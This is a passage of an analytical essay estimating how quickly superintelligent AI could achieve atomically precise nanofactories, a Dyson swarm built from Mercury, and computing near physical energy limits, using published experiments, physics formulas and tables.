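In the comments on the article, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that titotal was answering the wrong question. He wanted to know whether a million superintelligences could do in a few years what might well take ordinary human science 60. He thought insights would come easily to them, so either experimental data or computing power would limit them. Nobody knows how much of either they would need, so estimates should span many powers of ten. Since a million superintelligences could do vastly more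 research than people have done so far, he guessed there was about a 50% chance of some very powerful nanofactory, though only about 5% that it would use diamond.

titotal had set superintelligence aside for most of the article, so the objection was fair. Asked directly, titotal still guessed that a million superintelligences would not manage it within a few years. Yet the two agree on a good deal. Both think that some self-copying machine more impressive than bacteria is very probably possible, and that diamond is an unlikely material for it. Both take experiments seriously as a limit. They disagree mainly about how many experiments the work would take and how soon the laboratories could be ready. titotal thought an automated laboratory would probably take more than a few years to build. Kokotajlo thought it might take less than one, with people carrying out the AI's instructions in the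 meantime. Neither had much evidence, and Kokotajlo said his own number was a wild guess.

### What better thinking would have changed

CBN's results came three years after that exchange, and they give some idea of how the time was spent. The choice of diamond looks like a mistake that more thought could have prevented. By 2003 another team had moved single silicon atoms with purely mechanical force, and in 2004 Moriarty warned that it would be very hard even to find one tool with another. A superintelligence that had read the literature on imaging would probably have started with silicon. That would have saved the ten months in Nottingham and, more importantly, might have directed years of calculation to a surface that people could work with.

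titotal writes that those calculations were "completely useless" for building a nanofactory until someone could image diamond better. That now seems too harsh, because CBN's tool uses the same basic idea, a germanium atom in a diamond-like cage that holds a pair of carbon atoms.

The inverted microscope is the best evidence for Kokotajlo's side. Scanning tunnelling microscopes date from the early 1980s, and engineers have etched and heated silicon for much longer. What was missing was largely the idea of inverting the microscope, along with the chemistry to make the molecules. Better thinkers might have had the idea decades earlier, but they would still have needed to test it. Barrera and colleagues tried several ways of preparing the chip that gave poor control. They also found that heating silicon points to 1,100 °C for 30 seconds left them rough, while two minutes at 1,200 °C made them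 clean and flat.

Theory was less useful for predicting whether the tool would release the carbon. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the carbon's bond to the tool has a strength of 5.200 electronvolts, and its bond to the silicon 5.139. This slightly favours the carbon staying on the tool, but the difference is only about 1.4 kilocalories per mole, close to the error that chemists usually hope to stay within. In the experiments, the carbon nearly always went to the silicon. For the tool that removes silicon, Blue and colleagues calculated a much larger difference of about 0.3 electronvolts, and the tool behaved as they expected. A superintelligence with better methods could presumably settle many of the close cases too, though the 11 unexplained failures suggest that some surprises would appear only in the laboratory.

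Other delays had little to do with thinking. The early group was short of money, and the later work was secret. In *Nanofactory Roadmap*, Freitas and Merkle report that a roadmap they wrote in 2008 came out only in 2025. CBN still treats its underlying data as proprietary, holds patents, and has a commercial interest in the results. An AI without the company's cooperation would have to rediscover some of its know-how.

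The remaining experiments are fairly quick. Preparing a surface takes hours, depositing molecules takes five minutes, and no step in the published procedure takes months. Many microscopes could work in parallel, and at a rough guess of a million dollars each, a thousand would cost a billion, which is small compared with what AI companies spend on computing. AI can also do some of the operators' work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports on a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that manipulates individual molecules to build materials.

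The number of generations of tools is harder to reduce. Engineers would have to learn to reload the tools, handle more kinds of atoms, build solid parts, make those parts move and finally make a machine that copies itself. Each stage depends partly on the one before. If there are ten generations and each takes six months to build and test, the first self-copying machine would take five years, however many microscopes are running. If each takes two months, it would take under two years, which fits Cotra's timetable. Nobody knows how many generations would be needed or how long each would take. With human researchers, CBN took about eight years to get from buying Nanofactory Corporation to publishing its first reactions, so two months per generation would be an enormous acceleration.

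## Dyson swarms as a test case

In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that an alien civilisation would need more and more energy until it captured nearly all its star's light, and that astronomers could find it by detecting the heat it gave off. He used our own solar system to show that the idea was not absurd. Industry that grows 1% a year expands a trillionfold in about 3,000 years. Taking Jupiter apart would use as much energy as the Sun gives off in 800 years. Spread around the Sun at twice the Earth's distance, Jupiter's material would form a layer two or three metres thick.

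Many readers pictured a solid shell. According to Wright (2020), in *Dyson Spheres*, Dyson replied the same year that a solid shell would be "mechanically impossible" and that he had meant a swarm of objects on separate orbits. The Sun's gravity exerts no overall pull on a shell that surrounds it evenly, so nothing would keep the shell centred, and a small push could eventually send it into the Sun. The shell would also have to support its own weight. The stress in a thin shell is

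stress = GMρ / 2r

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, ρ the density of the material and r the shell's radius. A steel shell at the Earth's distance would be under about 3.5 trillion pascals, more than a thousand times what the strongest steel can bear, and making it thicker wouldn't help. A collector in orbit is falling freely, so it bears almost no load. It can also start work before the rest of the swarm exists.

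### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known construction plan comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, who wanted to know how easily a civilisation could send probes to other galaxies. They needed a huge power supply for the launches, and proposed to build it out of Mercury:

1. Machines set up one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
2. The panels power mining machines and mass drivers, which are electromagnetic launchers that throw the rock into space.
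3. Factories turn the rock into collectors, mostly thin mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells, and place them in orbit around the Sun.
4. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, where it digs up and launches more rock.

Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, comes to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, or a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Besides the size of the first array, the schedule depends on four assumptions:

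| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Share of the captured sunlight that reaches Mercury as useful power | one third |
| Share of that power that lifts material off the planet | one tenth |
| Time to turn material into collectors and place them | 5 years |
| Share of the material that is fit for collectors | one half |

With these values, Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of it leaves in the last four years. Processing the last material would presumably take another five years, so the swarm would be complete after about 36 years.

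Armstrong and Sandberg count from the point when fully automated machines are already working on Mercury. They assume that people will eventually automate every task that anyone can do, and allow up to a few millennia for it. Their 31-year estimate therefore doesn't include the time needed to develop the machines.

### Why energy is scarce only at the start

The energy needed to pull a planet completely apart against its own gravity is its binding energy. For a planet of uniform density, with mass M and radius R, it is

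U = 3GM² / 5R

Mercury's gravitational binding energy is about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun gives off in 1.3 hours. If only a third of the sunlight becomes useful power and a tenth of that lifts material, a complete swarm could still supply that energy in about 40 hours.

A single collector also quickly gathers enough energy to launch the material for another. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, each square metre receives about 9,000 watts, of which 300 go to lifting material. Building another square metre takes 7.8 kilograms of rock, half of which is waste, and lifting each kilogram takes about 9 megajoules. Each square metre can therefore launch the material for another in 2.7 days, and for about 670 more during the five years of processing.

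So the five years are a delay, not a doubling time. If the collector area grows at a steady rate g, and material takes τ years to become collectors, then

g = k e^(−gτ)

where k is 135 a year, the number of replacements whose material one collector can launch in a year. These are the resulting doubling times:

| Processing time | Doubling time of the swarm |
|---|---|
| 20 years | 2.3 years |
| 5 years | 8.5 months |
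| 1 year | 10 weeks |
| 1 month | 12 days |

The second row is close to the eight months implied by Armstrong and Sandberg's own schedule.

The model tracks energy but not the machines that use it. Removing nearly all of Mercury in four years would require the mass drivers to launch about 2.6 trillion tonnes a second. All the mines, quarries, farms and forests on Earth now yield about 100 billion tonnes a year. Someone would have to build the diggers, smelters and launchers for this, so the swarm can't double faster than that equipment does.

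If the whole operation, including its machines, starts with one square kilometre of working collectors and doubles at a fixed rate, it will collect as much energy as humanity now uses after about 13 doublings and surround the Sun after about 55.

| Doubling time | Matching humanity's energy use | Complete swarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 years | 4.6 years |
| 1 year | 13 years | 55 years |
| 5 years | 65 years | 275 years |

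Starting with a thousand times as many collectors would save only ten doublings. Binder estimates that automated industry on Earth would double every 14 months. At that rate, the first goal would take 15 years and the second 64. Industry on Mercury might well grow more slowly at first, because it would lack the mines, roads and suppliers that industry on Earth already has.

### The voyage to Mercury

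The first machines have to travel to Mercury, and the trip doesn't get shorter as the swarm grows. ESA's *Latest updates* (2026) reports that BepiColombo, a European and Japanese probe, entered orbit around Mercury on 21 November 2026, eight years after launch and after nine flybys of Earth, Venus and Mercury to adjust its speed. A power fault in 2024 delayed its arrival by 11 months, according to Space.com's *'A new mission starting today'* (2026), and a software fault then cut short the engine burn that put it into orbit.

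Nobody has yet made a controlled landing on Mercury. The planet has almost no air to slow a lander, so rockets have to do all the braking. BepiColombo, a mission to Mercury, weighed about four tonnes at launch. The first square kilometre of collectors would weigh 3,900 tonnes by Armstrong and Sandberg's figure for finished collectors, not counting the mines and factories. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) estimates the total area of all the solar panels people have sent into Earth orbit at very roughly a tenth of a square kilometre.

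Smith (2021), in *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, prefers Mars because a probe can reach it in about seven months and machines there would avoid Mercury's 449 °C days and −170 °C nights. Smith proposes building 5.5 billion satellites on Mars and launching them into orbit around it. Within 50 years of the start of construction, they would supply as much power as humanity used in 2019.

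The drawback of Mars is weaker sunlight. Smith calculates that a collector there needs 23 times the area of one at Mercury, but seems to have used 1.88, the length of Mars's year in Earth years, as its distance from the Sun. The correct distance, 1.52 times the Earth's, gives a factor of about 15. Smith also notes that iron makes up only 1% of Mercury's crust, because most of the planet's iron is in its core. The first collectors would therefore have to be made mainly of something else, such as aluminium, which Armstrong and Sandberg allow for.

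### A factory that makes all its own parts

A factory's closure is the share of its own parts and materials that it can make. *Replicating systems concepts* (1982) presents a NASA design for a lunar factory that would copy itself. One early design had 80% closure, according to *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), so a fifth of every new factory's mass would have to come from Earth.

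The last few per cent of a self-replicating factory are the hardest to copy. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) explains that making computer chips and other electronics requires heavy, complicated equipment, and that copying this equipment would take up much of the factory's effort. It proposes starting with simple machines and importing chips from Earth while the local industry grows and becomes more sophisticated. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) recommends designing machines around a few common rock minerals, even if that makes them less sophisticated.

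Importing chips from Earth works well for a small swarm but not for a complete one. If just one millionth of the collectors' mass had to come from Earth, that would be about 165 trillion tonnes, or some 1,600 years of all human material extraction at the current rate.

Published doubling times for space factories are mostly theoretical estimates. In the Space Studies Institute's *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review*, a workshop estimated that a 37-ton base on the Moon could make another mass driver, processing plant and machine shop in 90 days. But the base would produce only 23 tons of aluminium, iron and silicon in that time, so a complete copy would probably need supplies from Earth.

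In *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, Shubov (2021) wrote that nobody had built a self-replicating factory and nobody could know how long building one would take. That still appears to be true in 2026. Shubov suggested an easier version, in which people direct the factory and send it the most complicated parts.

Mining and refining are not much further along. Astronauts and probes have brought back less than half a tonne of rock from other worlds. In the best demonstration of processing, an instrument on a NASA rover made 122 grams of oxygen from the Martian atmosphere between 2021 and 2023. Nobody appears to have smelted metal from local rock beyond Earth, though companies have practised on imitation lunar soil.

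### Too hot to mine

Suppose the factories work and keep doubling. More and more power then arrives at Mercury, and most of it ends up as heat. A hot surface of area A and temperature T radiates at most

P = σAT⁴

where σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The blogger thequantummilkman, in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, used this to check the 31-year schedule. If all the Sun's power went to Mercury and became heat, the surface would reach about 97,000 kelvins. The machines would melt long before that.

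The table shows how long the work would take if Mercury's surface had to stay at a given temperature. The middle column uses the blogger's assumption that half the power goes to lifting the material. The last column uses Armstrong and Sandberg's figure of a tenth and counts the rest as heat.

| Surface temperature | Half the power lifts material | A tenth lifts material |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 13,000 years | 120,000 years |
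| 2,000 K (rock and iron melt) | 840 years | 7,600 years |
| 3,000 K (rock and iron boil) | 170 years | 1,500 years |
| 4,000 K (the most heat-resistant solids melt) | 50 years | 470 years |

These times should be about two thirds longer, because the planet's surface shrinks as machines remove material. Refining the rock in space instead of on the ground would shorten them, since much of the heat would no longer have to escape from the planet's surface.

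This objection seems to rule out taking all of Mercury apart in 31 years, at least with ordinary machines on its surface. It is a much weaker objection to building a useful swarm. At 2,000 kelvins, Mercury's surface can radiate over three million times as much power as humanity now uses, and the swarm would double about 35 times before it delivered that much.

A complete swarm may not need much of Mercury either. Armstrong and Sandberg expected the mirrors to be films about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts. Iron film that thin, covering the whole sphere, would weigh about 0.1% as much as Mercury. With Mercury's surface at 2,000 kelvins and their other assumptions unchanged, machines could launch that much material in about 25 years. Keeping the surface at 1,000 kelvins would increase the time to about 400 years. Launching the struts and engines would take additional time.

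The blogger also suggests mining asteroids, which can shed heat more easily because they are spread out. The asteroid belt has less than 1% of Mercury's mass, but that is about seven times what the film needs. Designers would have to build a smaller swarm if they used heavier collectors.

A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would also lie between the Sun and the Earth. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) finds that life on Earth could continue only if the sphere were outside the Earth's orbit. He proposes a partial sphere at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, which would turn 4% of the Sun's output into electricity and warm the Earth by less than 3 °C. It would use 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, more than the mass of all the silicate rock in Mercury, so its builders would also need material from other planets or moons.

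### Keeping the collectors apart

Collectors that cross each other's paths at tens of kilometres a second have to avoid colliding. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, estimates how long an unguided swarm would last. If the orbits are random and the swarm is about as thick as it is wide, a collector can expect its first collision after roughly

t = orbital period / 2πF

where F is the fraction of the Sun's light that the swarm blocks. At Mercury's distance the orbital period is 88 days, so a complete swarm has about two weeks. One that blocks 1% of the light has nearly four years, and one that just matches humanity's energy use has far longer than the age of the universe. Every collision scatters fragments that cause more collisions, so a dense swarm would quickly grind itself to dust. *Dust to Dust* (2026) repeats the warning for any filled swarm left to itself.

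Armstrong and Sandberg knew that the collectors would need careful coordination, but didn't consider this a major difficulty, because suitable arrangements of orbits exist and the collectors have plenty of power for steering. Lacki's calculation doesn't refute this, since he mainly asks whether astronomers could find swarms whose builders have died out, and he agrees that active upkeep could preserve a swarm.

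The collectors' steering would have to be extremely reliable. If each collector covered a square kilometre, a complete swarm would have about 42 million billion of them. If each failed once in 1,000 years on average, more than a million would fail every second, and other machines would have to remove each one within days. Operators today steer more than 10,000 active satellites around the Earth. A swarm of a few billion collectors would be easier to manage than a complete one because it would be nearly all empty space.

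### How much of the remaining work is design

Shubov thinks that developing the machinery to shape and assemble parts might alone take hundreds of thousands of expert-years of theory and experiment, though he later estimates tens of thousands for the whole manufacturing system. Even the higher figure is small for superintelligent AI, since a million AIs working at ten times human speed could do 500,000 expert-years of thinking in under three weeks. They could also plan the orbits, simulate the mass drivers and look for a factory design with fewer kinds of parts.

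Engineers could do much of the testing on Earth, with imitation rock in vacuum chambers and furnaces. But Mercury's weaker gravity may change how crushed rock flows and how molten metal separates from slag, and engineers can reproduce that gravity on Earth for only seconds at a time. Even on Earth, the pioneer plants RAND studied did worst when they handled solids. The Moon would be more convenient for practice than Mercury, since a spacecraft can reach it in a few days. But testing a machine on Mercury through one full cycle of heat and cold takes about half a year, because a day and night there last 176 Earth days.

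Suppose three generations of test machines have to follow one another, each taking half a year to build and half a year to test on Mercury. With direct flights of three and a half months, all three would take about four years. If each flight took as long as BepiColombo's, they would take 27 years. A workshop on Mercury could remake faulty parts without another flight, but that workshop would already be a large part of the self-sufficient factory.

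Superintelligence would do nearly all the design work, but flights and tests would probably take up most of the time until the first factory could copy itself. Epoch AI describes a common claim that Dyson swarms would exist a few years after AI takes over AI research. If testing took four years and the number of factories then doubled every year, the swarm would take about 17 years in total to match humanity's present energy use. If the number doubled every month, it would take about five years.

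## Computing close to physical limits as a test case

A logic gate that outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1 loses information, because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit must release at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature (300 K) the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, collected figures for conventional chips, which use far more:

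| Operation | Energy in joules | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Switch one logic gate | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ | 35,000 to 35 million |
| Send one bit across the chip | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 210 million |
| Read one bit from a separate memory chip | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 1.7 billion |

Smaller transistors need less energy to switch, but charging a wire of a given length takes about as much energy as before. The charge needed to raise the voltage of a centimetre of wire by a given amount hardly changed between 2007 and 2022.

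No reliable chip could run at the Landauer limit. Heat can push a bit over an energy barrier E with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT) at each opportunity, and that probability is one half when E equals the limit. If a chip has 80 billion transistors that each get 1.8 billion opportunities a second, the barriers have to be about 90 times the limit to keep such errors to one a year.

Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, an AI chip in wide use in 2026, can do about 15 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second on 1,400 watts. Each operation takes about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, or 30 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional designs could eventually reach 4.7 × 10¹⁵ such operations per joule, give or take a factor of about five. They calculate that this is 207 times the efficiency of Nvidia's 2022 H100, assuming a 16-bit operation takes 16 times the energy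 of a 4-bit one. It is about 440 times the efficiency of Blackwell Ultra, based on that chip's actual 4-bit speed.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses the 207-fold estimate for present technology. For chips that approach the Landauer limit, its arithmetic gives a factor of about three million, if an 8-bit operation erases ten bits. This leaves out wires and the margin against errors. A 90-fold margin alone would reduce the factor to about 35,000.

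Computers thousands of times more efficient than today's would therefore probably need a different kind of chip. The efficiency of graphics chips has been doubling roughly every 2.7 years, and at that pace even the 207-fold gain would take about 21 years.

Chicago Booth describes a study that found a far larger gap, with AI chips using about 50 quintillion times the minimum energy per token (a word or part of one). But that minimum covers only the 12 bits in the token, not the calculation that chooses it. More extreme bounds exist, such as Jacob Bekenstein's limit on how much information a region of space can hold, but they apply to any conceivable computer and don't predict what will be built.

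### Recovering the energy

When an ordinary chip changes a 0 to a 1, it connects a small capacitance C to a supply at full voltage V. The rush of charge wastes ½CV² as heat, and the chip later throws away the ½CV² it has stored. An adiabatic chip raises the supply voltage gradually instead, then lowers it gradually to draw the charge back out. If the rise takes time T and the charge flows through a resistance R, the loss is about

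(RC / T) × CV²

Raising the voltage over a time of 100 times RC wastes 1% of CV², a fiftieth of the usual charging loss. Doubling the time halves this loss, but the energy lost to leakage through the transistors grows with time and eventually outweighs the saving.

The supply can recover the charge only if the circuit keeps enough information to undo its last step. Reversible computing keeps this information by not erasing a bit until it has run the calculation backwards. Thornton (2026) points out in *RENESIS* that when a gate in an adiabatic chip does erase a bit, it loses energy on the scale of CV², which is far more than the Landauer limit. So reversible logic could save energy long before chips approach that limit.

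The drawback is speed, but Quanta Magazine (2025) explains that an operator can make up for it by running more chips, each more slowly, and still save energy. In the ideal case, ten chips at a tenth of the speed do the same work for a tenth of the energy. At present prices, the extra chips would cost far more than the energy they save. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000, so nine more chips would cost $270,000 and save $2,700. Automated factories could change that by making chips very cheap, and so could a shortage of power or cooling.

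According to DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, about a dozen programmes have built reversible hardware in the form of adiabatic test chips, many of which worked, but none became a commercial product. He mainly blames the inductors, the coils that store the recovered energy between steps. An inductor with quality factor Q loses roughly 2π/Q of its energy each cycle, so even one with a Q of 60 loses about a tenth.

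He proposes superconducting inductors, which have to be very cold. At 4 kelvin, even a perfect refrigerator uses 74 joules to remove one joule of heat, so the inductors make most sense for circuits that have to be cold anyway, such as controllers for quantum computers. Converting a high-end AI chip would take hundreds of layers of inductors.

Vaire Computing, a London company, has put logic and an energy-recycling power supply on one chip, called Ice River. In an August 2025 test, the chip drew around 30% less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives consistent figures for operation at 500 megahertz. A conventional version of the chip's adder would have wasted 1.41 times as much energy, and a conventional version of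 a plain capacitor array 1.77 times as much. Simulations had predicted a factor of two.

Vaire deliberately kept the logic on Ice River simple, using adders and shift registers, according to eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy*. The test therefore leaves out a full processor and its data transfers to and from memory, which use a lot of the energy in ordinary computers.

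*An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* (Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2025) reports that a chip from the University of Edinburgh used 2.1 to 6.8 times less energy than an equivalent conventional design. The chip sorts 8-by-8-pixel black-and-white pictures of arrows by which of four directions they point. It can't do any other task because its designers fixed the network in the circuit. It runs at 1 megahertz, about 1,800 times slower than an H100.

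Superintelligent AI could surely design better reversible circuits, since engineers still lay out most of them by hand. Better inductors would take new materials and many test chips, so progress on them would depend heavily on how long each chip takes to make.

### Thirty-three years to print with a new kind of light

Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through or off a patterned mask onto a wafer, a disc of silicon coated with a light-sensitive chemical called resist. Light of shorter wavelength can print finer lines. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, but air and glass absorb it, so an EUV machine must work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. A laser makes the light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin a second.

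Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese company NTT presented the first EUV images in 1986. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022) describes his audience as highly sceptical. Jos Benschop, who started the Dutch firm ASML's EUV programme in 1997, once predicted volume production by 2006. ASML shipped a prototype machine that year, a pre-production model in 2010 and a production model in 2013. The first phones with chips printed this way went on sale in 2019.

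ASML's *EUV lithography systems* reports that the company spent more than €6 billion on its own EUV research over 17 years. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) adds $200 million that Intel approved in 1992 and $250 million that Intel and its partners committed to American laboratories in 1997. DARPA, the American defence research agency, spent about $1 billion on advanced lithography of all kinds. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC committed $6 billion to ASML, but they got shares in return, so adding these sums together would overstate the cost.

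Engineers had expected the mirrors to be the hardest part. The German optics firm Zeiss made early breakthroughs around 2000, and the mirrors soon stopped being a critical problem.

The light source caused the longest delay. A factory needed about 250 watts of EUV light to print 125 wafers an hour. Shortly before the production model shipped, Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography has yet to find its way into the fab* reported that the model's light source should deliver 70 to 75 watts. The supplier, Cymer, did not announce a commercial 250-watt source until 2017, according to ERC Association's *EUV ERC Industry Partner Achieves Milestone in EUV Lithography*.

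Resists were also not ready in the mid-2000s. They had to print fine, even lines with little light, which is harder when the source is weak. Mask defects were another unsolved problem. After 2010, chipmakers had to adjust resists, masks and design software together, because a change in one affected the others.

Better judgement might have saved much of the first decade of work on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. In 1986 reviewers of an American proposal wrote that silicon chips would never need features as small as a tenth of a micron. In 1997 an industry task force still ranked EUV fourth among the candidates for the next printing method, and companies spent years on rival methods that failed. But some of the delay was reasonable, because engineers kept finding ways to print finer lines with older light sources.

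Superintelligent AI might also have worked out much sooner how to hit the tin effectively, by simulating the plasma. But it would still have needed to run the source for long periods to learn how quickly the parts next to the exploding tin wore out.

If AI had eliminated the 11 years between Kinoshita's talk and the start of ASML's programme, and halved the 22 years after that, EUV would still have taken 11 years. The halving is a guess, and a superintelligence might have chosen an easier method than EUV.

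### How often a chip plant can learn

A modern wafer goes through more than a thousand steps. Machines add a thin film, coat it with resist, print a pattern, etch away what the pattern exposes, clean the wafer and measure it, then repeat this for dozens of layers. Each patterned layer takes roughly a day, including the wait for machines, so an advanced wafer takes three to four months. Better equipment can shorten that time. VerWey cites ASML's estimate that printing a 7-nanometre chip takes nine lithography steps with EUV and 34 without it. At a day per step, EUV would save almost a month.

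If a wafer takes 13 weeks to process, engineers can use what they learn from one batch to improve the next only four times a year. Starting a batch every week gives them results every week, but by the time the first batch is finished, 12 others are on the line with the same faults. Giving test batches priority at every machine might halve the processing time and allow eight cycles a year.

These cycles raise the yield, the share of chips that work. If defects fall at random, with D of them per square centimetre, a chip of area A escapes them all with probability

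yield = e^(−AD)

| Defects per square centimetre | Yield of a 1 cm² chip | Yield of a chip the size of an H100 (8.1 cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 44% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% |

In practice, makers of large chips do better than this by switching off damaged sections and selling the rest.

Suppose a new process starts at 0.5 defects per square centimetre, each batch takes three months, and engineers remove 30% of the remaining defects after each one. Getting down to 0.1 or less takes five batches, or 15 months. If AI could trace twice as many faults from the same wafers and remove 60%, getting there would take two batches, or six months.

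Engineers can find some faults before a wafer is finished by inspecting it along the way and by running short tests that include only a few layers. A five-layer test takes about a week, so a plant can do around 50 a year in sequence. Simulation can rule out other faults before anyone makes a wafer. If partial tests and simulation removed half the defects in advance, the engineers in the example would need three full cycles instead of five, and AI that removed 60% per cycle would need one. Faults caused by interactions between early and late layers would still appear only in complete wafers.

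Building a new plant takes longer than any of this. It takes about two years in Taiwan, and TSMC's first Arizona plant took more than four from announcement to production. The plant also needs EUV printing machines. VerWey writes that each one has 100,000 parts from 5,000 suppliers, and ASML itself makes only about 15% of it. Hofman reports that in 2022, when ASML wanted to raise output from 40 machines a year to around 60, the main difficulty was getting suppliers to expand. Construction can overlap with work on yield at an existing plant, so the total time can be shorter than the sum of the two.

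### Better designs and software for existing plants

Ho and colleagues' figures imply that an H100 devotes roughly ten times as many transistors to each 16-bit operation as a bare multiplier would need. The extra transistors do jobs such as control. AI could design chips with much less of this overhead. They would be less flexible, but an existing plant could make them in a few months. Shrinking transistors towards the half-nanometre gates that Ho and colleagues consider as a lower bound would be much harder, and might require something like the atom-scale fabrication that CBN is attempting.

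The gains from AI-designed circuits have been modest so far. Genewein and colleagues mention improvements to production chips that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found in 2025. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips. It also sped up one of the calculations used to train the Gemini models by 23%, but this shortened the whole training process by only 1%, as Amdahl's law predicts for a calculation that takes up a small share of the time.

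Thornton's RENESIS, an open-source program from August 2026, automatically turns ordinary circuits into reversible ones. He developed it with the help of an AI agent. Optional extra steps improved 15 of the 19 circuits he had set aside for testing, and the median energy was 9% below the program's default result. These savings are calculated, and the chips have yet to be made.

Software has improved much faster than hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, while better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given AI result about threefold a year. Over the four years TSMC's Arizona project took, those rates would give a fivefold gain from hardware and an 81-fold gain from algorithms.

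Better algorithms get more useful work out of each operation, without bringing the chip any closer to the Landauer limit. For someone who wants more AI per joule, that matters just as much as a more efficient chip. Forethought estimates that software could improve by a factor of about a trillion, compared with about 100 for conventional chips. The software estimate comes from a rough comparison between training an AI model and a human lifetime of learning, so it could be wrong by many powers of ten. It also applies only to AI. An engineer who needs better algorithms for simulating how electrons move through a new material can't assume that they will improve threefold a year.
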